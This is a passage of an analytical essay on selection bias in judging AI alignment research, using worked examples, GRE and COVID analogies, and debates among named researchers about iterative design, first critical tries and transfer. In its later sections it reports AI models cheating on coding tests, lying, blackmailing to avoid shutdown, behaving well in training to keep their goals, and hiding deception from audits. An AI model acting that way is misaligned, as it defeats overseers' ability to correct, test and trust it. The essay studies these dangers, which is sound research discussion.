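| Separate bars, or tractability alone | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 to 1.3 |
| Lethality deters | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

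Depending on the selection rule, tractable problems in the population could be lethal more often than others or far less often. Selection would fully explain the critic's estimate if the interaction ratio were 0.27, for example if researchers studied two thirds of the problems with both traits, half of those with exactly one and a tenth of those with neither. These rates are not far-fetched, but a defender of the field who tries ratios until one gives an odds ratio of 1 has shown only that such a ratio exists. Both sides should commit to a range of ratios, and give reasons for it, before they see how it affects the result.

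They should also vary how the traits interact in their effect on selection. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that simulations of selection bias typically vary how strongly each trait affects selection, and recommend varying the interaction as well or instead.

One check uses only the studied problems. Griffith and colleagues suggest looking within the sample for correlations between things that ought to be unrelated. A problem's fit with a laboratory's existing software might affect who takes it up, but it shouldn't affect how many people the problem could kill. If the studied problems that suit existing software turned out to be less lethal than the rest, that would be a sign that researchers let convenience make up for low stakes. Finding no such difference would be less informative, because selection that sets a separate bar for each trait also leaves the traits uncorrelated. That requires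 the influences on selection to multiply exactly, which Griffith and colleagues think highly unlikely, but the result for mothers' depression in the parents' study suggests that they can come close.

### What 30 problems can show

With 30 problems, a correlation of -0.30 has a 95% interval of about -0.60 to 0.07. The usual method converts the correlation r to ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 - r)], here -0.31, adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(30 - 3), or 0.38, and converts the two results back to correlations. So the critic's list is compatible with either a strong negative correlation among studied problems or a slight positive one. If the correlation stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with 44 problems, and about 320 would be enough to estimate the correlation to within 0.1 either way.

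These intervals account only for chance in which problems ended up on the list. They assume that the ratings are correct and the problems are independent. They describe studied problems, so they don't include uncertainty about the selection rule.

### Splitting one problem into several

What counts as a single problem is partly a matter of taste, and it affects the correlation even when the research and its dangers stay the same. Suppose that one of the eight problems with both traits on the critic's list is stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon. She could reasonably divide it into five, for chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and computer weapons, which would weaken the correlation from -0.30 to -0.20. If she instead divided one of the ten problems that are only tractable into five, the correlation would strengthen to -0.37.

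Splitting every problem evenly can make the interval too narrow. If each of the 30 problems became four, all with the scores of the original, the correlation would still be -0.30, but a naive calculation would count 120 separate problems. The interval would shrink to between -0.45 and -0.13 and exclude zero, even though the split added no information. To avoid this, the critic can give the pieces of each original problem a combined weight of one and calculate the interval from the 30 originals. The critic should also decide how finely to divide the problems before anyone rates them, and repeat the analysis with coarser and finer lists to see whether the result changes.

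Studied problems are probably split more finely than neglected ones, because people find the parts of a problem by working on it. Suppose researchers study two of four problems that are tractable but not lethal, so the chance of study is 50%. If they divide each of their two into five, while the neglected two stay whole, the list has ten studied problems out of twelve, and the chance of study appears to be 83%. Weighting by that figure gives a total of twelve problems instead of four. Dividing the unstudied problems as finely as the studied ones would correct this, but that is hard to do for problems nobody has examined closely.

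### Test scores among admitted physics students

American universities have long used the GRE, a standardised test with a separate paper in physics, to help choose doctoral students. Casey Miller and four co-authors compared students' GRE scores and undergraduate grades with whether they finished a PhD. According to Equity in Graduate Education's *Virtual Journal Club*, their sample was nearly 4,000 students in 27 physics programmes. They concluded that the typical admissions criteria fail to predict completion, but everyone in the data had already been admitted somewhere.

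Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected that the analysis suffered from range restriction and "collider-like stratification bias", among other faults. The analysis stratified students by the tier of their programme. A student's tier probably depends on both her test scores and her other strengths, such as research experience. If so, tier is a collider, and comparing students within a tier can hide a real effect of the scores.

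Suppose, as an extreme case, that a student's chance of finishing depends on the sum of her test score and her other strengths, and that programmes sort students so well that everyone in a tier has the same sum. Within each tier, students with higher test scores have correspondingly fewer other strengths, so the scores don't predict who finishes, even though they would predict it well among all applicants. Small (2020), in *The usefulness of GRE scores*, likewise pointed to competition in which the more desirable programmes attract the students most likely to succeed, and argued that the study did not show that GRE scores lack predictive power.

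*Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2020) rejects the criticism and defends the original analysis as sound. It also presents a new model that allows for differences between individual programmes instead of using tiers, and finds the same effect of the physics test as before. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the tiers themselves drove the result, but a less convincing answer to the general worry, because the same qualities that affect which tier a student enters also affect which programme they attend. To the extent that the new model compares students within programmes, it may have the same weakness.

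*Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), a follow-up on the same students, added their graduate grades to test whether the admissions criteria predict completion directly or through grades. This raises a similar difficulty, because Griffith and colleagues warn that adjusting for a variable that lies between a cause and its effect can introduce collider bias, just as selecting on it can. Graduate grades presumably reflect both what the GRE measures and qualities it misses, such as persistence, which also help people finish. A reanalysis of enrolled students also can't include the applicants whom every programme rejected, and nobody observed how likely they were to finish.

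A critic of alignment research could repeat the tier mistake by comparing problems within one laboratory or one funder's portfolio. If the laboratory takes on problems of about the same overall appeal, its most tractable ones will tend to be its least lethal, whether or not the same pattern holds across the field or the whole population of problems.

### COVID-19 among people who had a test

Early in the pandemic, researchers looked for COVID-19 risk factors among people with known infections, mostly those who had taken a test or gone to hospital. Griffith and colleagues illustrate the resulting selection bias with a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which health workers got tests whatever their symptoms and everyone else got one only if they were ill enough for hospital. Among the people tested, health workers would seem to have mild cases, even if heavy exposure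 to the virus made them sicker than average. This way of selecting people is similar to the "at least one trait" rule for alignment problems.

Griffith and colleagues examined how selective COVID-19 testing was in UK Biobank, a large study that follows the health of British volunteers. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had data on COVID-19 tests. Of the 2,556 characteristics the researchers checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having had a test, after allowing for the number of comparisons. These included frailty, medication, air pollution, diet and ancestry. Any of them could therefore appear to be linked to infection among the tested participants only because of who got tested.

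That result shows how much bias was possible, but not how much there was. The obvious next step was to weight the tested participants, but Griffith and colleagues explain that this required strong assumptions, because they didn't know how infection affected the chance of a test, and so how many untested participants had the virus. We also don't know how lethal the unstudied problems are. Even complete test results would have described only UK Biobank's volunteers, who aren't a random sample of the British population, just as a list of unstudied problems contains only the ones that somebody noticed.

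Researchers using data from a symptom-tracking app checked whether selection could explain one of their findings. Some people feared that ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure, made infection more likely. App users who took these drugs were twice as likely to report an infection based on their symptoms, and an earlier, smaller batch of the data had given an odds ratio above 4. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead looked mildly protective, though there was no good evidence of an association in either direction. The researchers then tried a range of assumptions about who took part and found that non-random participation was enough to explain the original link.

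Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation for such unstable results, but they admit that the direction of the bias is hard to predict. People with symptoms may be more likely to remember to log them, while those with the worst symptoms may be too ill to use an app.

Griffith and colleagues made a similar calculation for a report that smokers seemed to be protected from infection. Smokers were 5% of the sample and 27% of the general population. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and tried many combinations of the baseline chance of selection, the effect of infection on that chance, and the interaction between infection and smoking. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone at least doubled or halved the odds ratio. This figure depends on which combinations they tried, so it isn't the probability that selection explains the report.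 But it suggests that selection could have an effect this large without bizarre assumptions.

Information from outside the sample can narrow the possibilities. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, does this with data from beyond the hospital. According to the paper, only about 15% of cases, the most severe, need hospital care. A funder's records of rejected proposals could serve the same purpose for alignment, especially if they included the reviewers' scores.

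Without such a file, the critic could at least copy the comparison that exposed the trouble with the app data, by calculating the correlation between tractability and lethality separately for published papers, funded grants and projects inside companies. Large differences would suggest that the way people choose problems strongly affects the correlation. Similar results would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, since companies, funders and journals may all favour the same problems for the same reasons.

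## Problems that stay unsolved and problems that cause catastrophe

Several well-known arguments in alignment are only about the problems that stay unsolved, the possible futures that end in catastrophe, or the problems still open when a company releases a system. These arguments don't depend on which problems researchers take up. Each of these restrictions can make the remaining problems look mostly intractable, even if tractability and lethality are unrelated across all problems.

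### What remains after researchers solve the easy problems

Suppose there are 100 lethal problems, half of them tractable, and researchers solve 90% of the tractable ones and 20% of the intractable ones. That leaves 5 tractable problems and 40 intractable ones, so 89% of the unsolved problems are intractable. Anyone who looked at the problems that could still kill people would correctly conclude that nearly all of them were hard to work on.

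Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds that a problem is intractable start at 1, and learning that it is unsolved multiplies them by the ratio of the two failure rates:

1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 8, or eight to one.

This doesn't depend on a correlation between tractability and lethality, since every problem in the example is lethal. Adding 100 nonlethal problems with the same mix and success rates would leave another 5 tractable and 40 intractable problems unsolved. Half of the unsolved problems at each level of tractability would then be lethal, the same share as in the population. Staying unsolved isn't a collider here because it depends only on tractability, just as being studied isn't a collider when researchers choose problems for tractability alone.

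The share of intractable problems among the unsolved ones is also a poor guide to whether researchers chose well:

| Tractable problems solved | Tractable left | Intractable left | Intractable share of unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 40 | 44% |
| 50% | 25 | 40 | 62% |
| 90% | 5 | 40 | 89% |
| 98% | 1 | 40 | 98% |

Each tractable problem the field solves makes it easier to accuse the field of having worked on the wrong problems. A fairer test compares the problems that remain with those that would have remained if nobody had worked on the tractable ones. Suppose each unsolved lethal problem independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With 45 problems left, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.98 to the power of 45, or about 40%. Without the work on tractable problems, 90 would be left and the chance would be about 16%.

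The unsolved problems do matter for deciding what to work on next. The first round of work solved 45 tractable problems and 10 intractable ones. A second round with the same success rates would solve 4 or 5 of the remaining tractable problems and 8 of the remaining intractable ones, so researchers who were right to start with tractable problems could then be right to switch to intractable ones. But the 10 intractable problems already solved were probably the easiest of the 50. If current methods can't solve the other 40, the last 5 tractable problems would still be the better choice.

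This kind of sorting may partly explain philosophy's reputation for slow progress. In November 2025, the researcher Wei Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of AI risks, many of them philosophical, that he had tried to make easier to understand. A reply in the discussion suggests that philosophical problems are the ones left over when fields such as mathematics and engineering develop faster methods for their own. If so, philosophy looks slow partly because questions stop counting as philosophy once someone finds a quick way to answer them.

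Staying unsolved becomes a collider if researchers also try harder on lethal problems. If, among the earlier 400 problems, with 100 of each kind, researchers solve 90% of those with both traits, 50% of those that are only tractable, 20% of those that are only lethal and 10% of those with neither, then 10, 50, 80 and 90 remain unsolved, respectively. One in six of the unsolved tractable problems is lethal, compared with nearly half of the unsolved intractable ones. A critic who surveyed open problems would find the tractable ones mostly harmless because researchers had sensibly dealt with the tractable lethal ones first.

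### Catastrophe and the iterative design loop

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this loop works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people can usually fix the problems they can see. Most of the possible futures in which AI kills us are therefore ones where the loop fails. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should generally focus on those futures.

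The claim about where catastrophes happen is another use of Bayes' theorem, and even an optimist can accept it. Suppose the loop works in 70% of worlds, and AI causes a catastrophe in 2% of those and in 60% of the rest. Then 1.4% of all worlds have a catastrophe despite a working loop, and 18% have a catastrophe and a failed loop. The loop has therefore failed in about 93% of the worlds where a catastrophe happens.

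A problem has to be both lethal and unsolved to cause a catastrophe, and poor feedback makes a problem more likely to stay unsolved. The problems that kill people will therefore tend to be ones with poor feedback, even if feedback and lethality are unrelated among all problems.

Wentworth mentions two familiar ways for the loop to fail. A sudden jump in capabilities could leave people only one attempt, or a system could behave well to deceive them. Most of his essay is about less dramatic failures. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does, has the same fault. It fixes some problems but also rewards mistakes that people overlook.

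Wentworth's other examples involve people who don't know what to look for. In one, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harms appeared only after decades of widespread use. In an example he borrows from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, trial and error can show what would persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should vote for her.

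These examples make it plausible that feedback fails for some lethal problems, but they don't show how often it fails or how much anyone can do when it does.

### Worlds in the middle

One commenter objected that Wentworth had divided a spectrum into two cases. Iteration can work more or less well, and humanity survives if it works well enough. Research on techniques such as RLHF could improve iteration, and might allow humanity to survive in worlds where iteration would otherwise fall a little short.

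Wentworth replied that companies will iterate whether or not alignment researchers help. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and testers look for faults. Developers already know how to collect examples of bad behaviour and train models to avoid it. If that kind of work can align AI, he argued, it will happen by default, and alignment researchers add nothing to it. He accepted that his argument holds only if worlds where the extra research would decide the outcome are rare enough to ignore.

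The commenter thought near misses might not be so rare. RLHF might work only because people had done a lot of research on it in advance, or it might fail early enough for researchers to develop something better. The commenter also noticed that Wentworth put the chance of iteration failing close to 1, which meant Wentworth didn't really believe in two large groups of worlds with a gap between them. Wentworth agreed. He thought iteration would almost certainly fail, but that if he was wrong, ordinary commercial iteration would almost certainly be enough. The commenter replied that anyone less sure that iteration would fail should probably still aim for the near misses, even if they were 5% of worlds rather than 50%.

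An example shows how much depends on that percentage. Suppose ordinary engineering is enough in 30% of worlds, and catastrophe follows in all the others unless researchers do something more. Extra iterative research has an effect only in middle worlds, where it would prevent the catastrophe half the time. A programme of other research has an effect only in hard worlds, where it would prevent the catastrophe 2% of the time.

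| Middle worlds | Hard worlds | Share of catastrophes in hard worlds | Worlds saved by iterative research | Worlds saved by other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 99% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 65% | 93% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 71% | 10% | 1.0% |

If 5% of worlds are middle worlds, 93% of catastrophes happen where iteration is useless, yet iterative research still saves nearly twice as many worlds as the alternative. The two programmes do equally well when about 2.7% of worlds are middle worlds. But if the alternative could prevent the catastrophe in 10% of hard worlds, it would save 6.5% of all worlds in the second row, and Wentworth's advice would be right. The choice between the programmes therefore depends on how much each one can achieve as well as on where most catastrophes happen.

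Another commenter wrote that iteration may find a solution eventually, but people have only so many rounds before something irreversible happens. Wentworth agreed that this was a better way to put the problem, and it helps in thinking about how common middle worlds are. Suppose the number of rounds needed could be anything from one to ten billion, with each power of ten equally likely. Doubling the number of rounds people complete before the deadline would then save log10(2) ÷ 10, or 3%, of worlds. If the range covered only two powers of ten, doubling would save 15%, provided the deadline fell within that range. Wentworth's belief that near misses are unlikely therefore makes sense if the difficulty of alignment is extremely uncertain. To double the number of rounds, alignment researchers would have to complete as many as companies do by default. Adding 10% would save only 0.4% of worlds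 over the wider range.

Max Harms gives rough odds for iterative design in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI system of about human level that mostly accepts correction and shutdown in situations like those in its training, and asks whether a very careful team could improve it step by step until it reliably did so everywhere. He gives a 25% chance that a jump in capabilities would ruin the attempt, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about what the team was aiming at would. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or roughly 11%. Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud. Without the assumption of independence, the same three figures allow a chance of success anywhere from 0 to 30%, depending on how much the dangers overlap.

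Harms and Wentworth both expect such an attempt to fail, but Wentworth is sure of it. He replied to Harms that training can reward a system for sounding as though it has searched its own mind for problems, but not for actually searching, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms's 11% may include some worlds where ordinary care would be enough, and the rest requires a team much more cautious than a company in a race might be, so it isn't an estimate of middle worlds either.

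Wentworth also complains that RLHF could be harmful as well as unnecessary. If it hides problems, research on it could cause catastrophes in worlds where ordinary iteration would have worked. In the second row of the table, causing a catastrophe in one of every twelve such worlds would cancel the entire benefit of iterative research. The research would then be worse than wasted because of RLHF's effect on later feedback, and it would be no less harmful if most catastrophes happened in worlds where iteration worked.

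### Problems still open at deployment

Dai set out the argument behind his list in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy a system while it seems unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy anyway. The problems still unsolved at deployment will therefore be mostly illegible. Dai concludes that solving legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution.

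Suppose there are 20 legible and 20 illegible problems, all equally lethal, and that researchers solve four legible problems and one illegible problem a year. If leaders wait until no legible problems remain, they deploy after five years with 15 illegible problems open. If extra researchers raise the legible rate to five a year, leaders deploy after four years with 16 illegible problems open, one more than without the extra researchers.

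But suppose leaders deploy after three years regardless. Without the extra researchers, 8 legible and 17 illegible problems are still open. The extra researchers solve three of the legible ones, all of them lethal, and leave the illegible ones unchanged. In this example, extra work on legible problems does more harm than good only if leaders are more than 75% likely to wait.

Even if leaders always wait, the harm may not come from work on the most tractable problems. The example assumes that one group of researchers works through the legible problems in turn. If separate teams work on them in parallel, deployment has to wait for the slowest team. Solving a quick problem in one year instead of two doesn't change the deployment date if another legible problem takes five. Dai's warning would then apply to work on the hardest legible problem.

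Several commenters doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok adopted that name. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 commentary on the AI company's safety policy, objects that the policy contains no check that a model must pass before release. The commentary also interprets Anthropic as saying that the company will keep pace with competitors even when a release would be unsafe. This is a critic's interpretation, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a particular dangerous model.

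Dai answered that anyone who doubts leaders will wait for legible problems to be solved can instead read them as "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". His examples for most companies include models that express a desire for human extinction or help people build biological weapons. This keeps the argument valid but narrows it, since it no longer applies to problems that leaders understand and ignore. It still covers chatbots giving instructions for a weapon, a problem that is both tractable and lethal. One commenter said Dai's post had made them care slightly less about protecting against that kind of threat. That could be a serious mistake if a company would have released the system even without the protection.

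Dai says he came up with the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. Carlsmith described his job there as helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that specifies how they should behave. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because this document was poor. If Carlsmith had not joined, the document would have been worse and dangerous AI would have arrived just as soon. Solving a problem like this one reduces the danger without bringing dangerous AI any sooner.

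The same commenter challenged Dai's assumption that legible and illegible problems can be compared at equal tractability. The commenter argued that legible problems tend to be more tractable, because being able to demonstrate a problem in a real system makes it easier for researchers to work on and also helps leaders understand it. If so, the illegible problems left at deployment will also tend to be intractable, as in the earlier example of unsolved problems. Time spent on them would then achieve less on average than the same time spent on legible ones. A researcher would have to weigh that difference against the risk that work on legible problems brings deployment forward.

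Wentworth found Dai's conclusion close to his own but was less worried about losing time. He was concerned that people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse, and RLHF was again his main example.

Dai's argument also leaves open whether the illegible problems are lethal. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* suggested that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing clearly how it would cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. Suppose a problem has an even chance of being lethal, and that within ten years somebody finds a convincing explanation of how it would cause a catastrophe for 80% of lethal problems and for none of the harmless ones. A problem that still has no explanation after ten years then has a one in six chance of being lethal. But if people have a blind spot for this kind of problem, they might find an explanation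 for only 20% of the lethal ones, and the chance would still be 44%.

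## What the argument about lethal problems needs beyond selection

Written out in full, the critics' argument against current alignment research has four premises:

1. Researchers choose problems for their feedback.
2. Across the whole population of problems, lethal ones tend to give less feedback.
3. What researchers learn from problems with good feedback doesn't carry over to the others.
4. Other work would reduce the risk more.

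The critics conclude that current research leaves most of the risk in place. They don't need the fourth premise to reach that conclusion, but they do need it to criticize researchers' choices. If nothing else would work better, researchers are doing the best they can even if most of the risk remains.

### An argument that doesn't need a correlation

None of these premises is about a correlation among studied problems. In the earlier example of 400 problems, 50 of the 200 tractable ones might be lethal, compared with 100 of the 200 intractable ones. If researchers study every tractable problem and no others, tractability doesn't vary among the studied problems, so it can't be correlated with lethality there. But they still leave 100 of the 150 lethal problems unstudied.

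A negative correlation between tractability and lethality among studied problems wouldn't be enough to support the critics' argument either. Under the additive rule, where each trait adds to a problem's chance of being studied, the tractable problems that researchers study are less often lethal than the intractable ones they study, but researchers still study 140 of the 200 lethal problems.

The first two premises imply that studied problems are less lethal than average, whereas a compensating rule makes them more lethal than average. If a compensating rule created the correlation, that weakens the case of critics who cite the correlation as evidence.

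Even a low average doesn't show that the field has left an unusual amount of risk in place. Suppose researchers study 80% of 200 tractable problems and 10% of 200 intractable ones, or 180 in all. If 50 of the tractable problems and 100 of the intractable ones are lethal, researchers study 50 of the 150 lethal problems and leave about 67% unstudied. Picking 180 problems at random would still leave 55% of the lethal ones unstudied. Any field that can study only a minority of problems will miss most of the lethal ones unless it looks for them. Most of the critics' case therefore depends on whether lessons carry over and on what else researchers could do.

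### Why lethal problems might give less feedback

The case for premise 2 is mostly causal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment and one of the most pessimistic, argued in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone if its aims are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if they fail on that try, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. He thought that people would work out a solution within a century if they had unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from not having them.

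The more likely a kind of failure is to be fatal to everyone, the less feedback people get before a fatal one. If each failure has probability q of being fatal to everyone, an average of (1 - q) ÷ q nonfatal failures happen first. That is 99 if q is 1%, but only one if q is 50%.

Some failures also go unnoticed. If people notice only 2% of the nonfatal ones, a problem with a q of 1% gives about two warnings instead of 99. Harmless problems can be hard to notice too, so concealment supports premise 2 only if dangerous systems hide their failures better or have more reason to hide them.

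Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, argues that deception can make an AI system's safety hard to test. Engineers who crash a test car get a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. But if researchers change how they train a deceptive AI system and then catch it deceiving them less often, they may have made it either more honest or better at deception. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests, until an investigation found he had been doping throughout his career.

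Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, describes how training could stop providing feedback on a system's goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he expects companies to train systems on long-term tasks such as running a business, because such systems would be valuable. This training rewards gaining resources and influence, and enough of it could give a system long-term goals of its own. The system would then have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals. Training that rewards only results would no longer correct those goals, since the system would get the same rewards whatever they were.

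These mechanisms apply best to systems that pursue their own aims. They don't apply to a chatbot that gives instructions for a weapon, a problem that can be lethal but that a team can test for in an afternoon. Premise 2 is plausible as a tendency, but nobody knows how strong the tendency is.

### The dispute over the first critical try

Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions to answer.

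He was more concerned that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had much less effect on the scientific one.

Christiano also wrote that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable research. So he accepts much of premise 1, as Wentworth does, but denies that lethal problems cannot be studied experimentally.

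Yudkowsky had also argued that many problems won't appear until systems are already dangerous. For example, he expected that only very capable systems would deliberately look better aligned than they are. If this deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will first appear after it. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argued that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies and the later problems make no difference, but solving it would restore feedback on those problems and let researchers study them too. On his account, this makes deception more important to solve than it would seem as one item on a long list.

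Carlsmith separates the claims further in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't deadly poison, but it almost never is. People also sometimes get complicated things right first time by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to the real one, as they did with the Moon landing. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry is that such practice won't work for AI, which is a separate claim from the need to succeed first time.

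He also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He focuses on the point at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He thinks people may be able to spread power widely enough, and keep defences strong enough, to stop any single system from reaching that point. Stopping a group of systems from reaching it together looks harder to him, because people may need some powerful systems to keep the others in check.

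In May 2026, Yudkowsky restated his view in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with space probes as his main examples. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 11 months, then lost contact three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without the engineers' experience from earlier probes and good understanding of the physics, but these weren't enough to save it.

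His other example is about losing the means of correction. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that they could fix problems after launch. In 1982, they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates.

One commenter on the essay concluded that the disagreement had to be about how much transfers from earlier experiments, and that the essay gave no way to quantify this. Another observed that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. The Moon landing and Mars Observer were also both first attempts, and only one succeeded. These examples show that a first attempt can succeed or fail, but not how likely either outcome is for AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky now agree that the critical try has to succeed and that earlier experiments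 teach people something. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about premise 3.

### What misbehaving models have shown

Researchers have seen a lot of misbehaviour by AI models since early 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls models that cheated on coding tests and lied. Most of the models he discusses were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. He became nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

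By the end of the year, Leike thought the memo had aged badly. Simple changes, such as adding some training examples and prompts, had cut one category of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail, to essentially zero in Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's main measure was an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He calls this audit very imperfect but the best measure available.

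This is evidence against a strong version of premise 2. Deception and resistance to shutdown could be lethal in a more capable system. Here they appeared early and did little damage, and researchers used the feedback to reduce them.

Critics can reply that researchers only know about the misbehaviour they caught. Hubinger similarly observes that the misaligned characters models have adopted so far were all easy to detect, because the models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning, hid them poorly, and revealed them in made-up scenarios. But suppose that half of all deceptive tendencies are clumsy and half are skilful, and that audits catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilful ones. About 95% of the known cases would then be clumsy. If there were no skilful deception, the figure would be 100%, and it would be hard to tell the difference from a few dozen known cases.

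Leike offers some evidence that better hiding doesn't explain the improvement. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could lead them to behave better than usual. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model much more likely to notice tests. The final model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If it had only been behaving well for the tests, it should have looked more misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness of tests has a small effect compared with the progress in alignment. He doesn't claim this for other companies' models.

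Hubinger's own list of dangers fits premise 2. At the beginning of 2024, he estimated the chance that each of three would be catastrophic:

| Danger | Estimate in 2024 | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Plenty, mostly reassuring |
| Reinforcement learning brings out misaligned characters | 10–15% | Some, on an easy version |
| Long-term tasks produce misaligned agents | 20–25% | Very little |

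The danger he rated highest had given the least feedback. He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, and he still considers the last danger the most concerning. But if lethality and feedback were unrelated, three dangers would still fall into this order by chance one time in six. Lethality also may not be why feedback was missing. Companies hadn't yet done much training on long-term tasks, and feedback may improve when they do.

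### How much has to carry over

Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because researchers don't need everything they learn to carry over. Let f be the *transfer fraction*, the share of progress on a tractable problem that also counts as progress on a lethal one. Then

benefit to the lethal problem = progress on the tractable problem × f.

Suppose a year of direct work on the lethal problem achieves one unit of progress, and a year of work on the tractable problem achieves ten. Working on the tractable problem then helps the lethal problem more than direct work does if more than a tenth of the progress carries over. In general, the break-even fraction is the speed of direct work divided by the speed of tractable work.

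This puts premises 2 and 4 in tension. The less feedback lethal problems give, the slower direct work on them is likely to be, and the less progress has to transfer from tractable problems for tractable work to be the better choice. If direct work were a hundred times slower, 1% would be enough. The critics' argument therefore works only if lethal problems are hard to learn about from easier ones but not much slower to work on directly. Both conditions would hold if Wentworth is right that people with a physicist's training can see how to approach the hard problems.

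Tractable problems may also carry some risk of their own. Suppose each unit of progress on the tractable problem directly removes a twentieth as much risk as a unit on the lethal one. The total benefit of a year of work on the tractable problem is then 10 × (0.05 + f), and the break-even fraction falls to 5%. If the direct benefit were a tenth, work on the tractable problem would be as good as work on the lethal one even with no transfer.

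However, tractable problems run out, which favours the critics. If ten units solve the problem completely, researchers who stay in the area for five years, refining a finished solution, contribute 10 × f to the lethal problem, whereas direct work would have contributed five units. The break-even fraction is then 50%. If they move to the lethal problem after the first year, it is 10% again. So even with fairly good transfer, a field can go wrong by working for too long on problems it has already solved.

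Averages can also mislead when a problem needs a minimum amount of progress before the critical try. Suppose researchers have two years, the tractable problem won't run out in that time, and f is equally likely to be 0 or 30%. The average f is 15%, above the break-even fraction.

| Progress needed on the lethal problem | Chance that direct work is enough | Chance that tractable work is enough |
|---|---|---|
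| 1 unit | 100% | 50% |
| 2 units | 100% | 50% |
| 5 units | 0% | 50% |
| 10 units | 0% | 0% |

Direct work achieves two units for certain, while tractable work achieves either nothing or six. If the lethal problem needs only two units, direct work is the better choice, even though tractable work achieves more on average. If it needs five, only tractable work has a chance of solving it. So when a problem is very hard, Yudkowsky's question of whether people learn enough can favour working on tractable problems and hoping the results transfer.

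### Transfer from one generation of models to the next

Lessons from today's experiments may have to carry over through several generations of models. If five generations separate these experiments from the critical try, and 80% of the lessons carry over at each step, about 33% remain at the end. At 60% per step, only 8% remain, which is below the break-even fraction of a tenth. For tractable work to remain the better choice, at least 63% must carry over at each step.

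But researchers don't have to rely on today's lessons if they can study every generation before the next one arrives. They can relearn what they lost at each step, so only the last step matters. Christiano expects something like this. He sees no need for a large leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow. Soares, writing in 2022 about plans he thought missed the hard part of alignment, expected a sharp jump in capabilities to break many of a system's existing alignment properties. Most of what researchers had learned would still apply after a small last step, but perhaps almost none of it after a large one.

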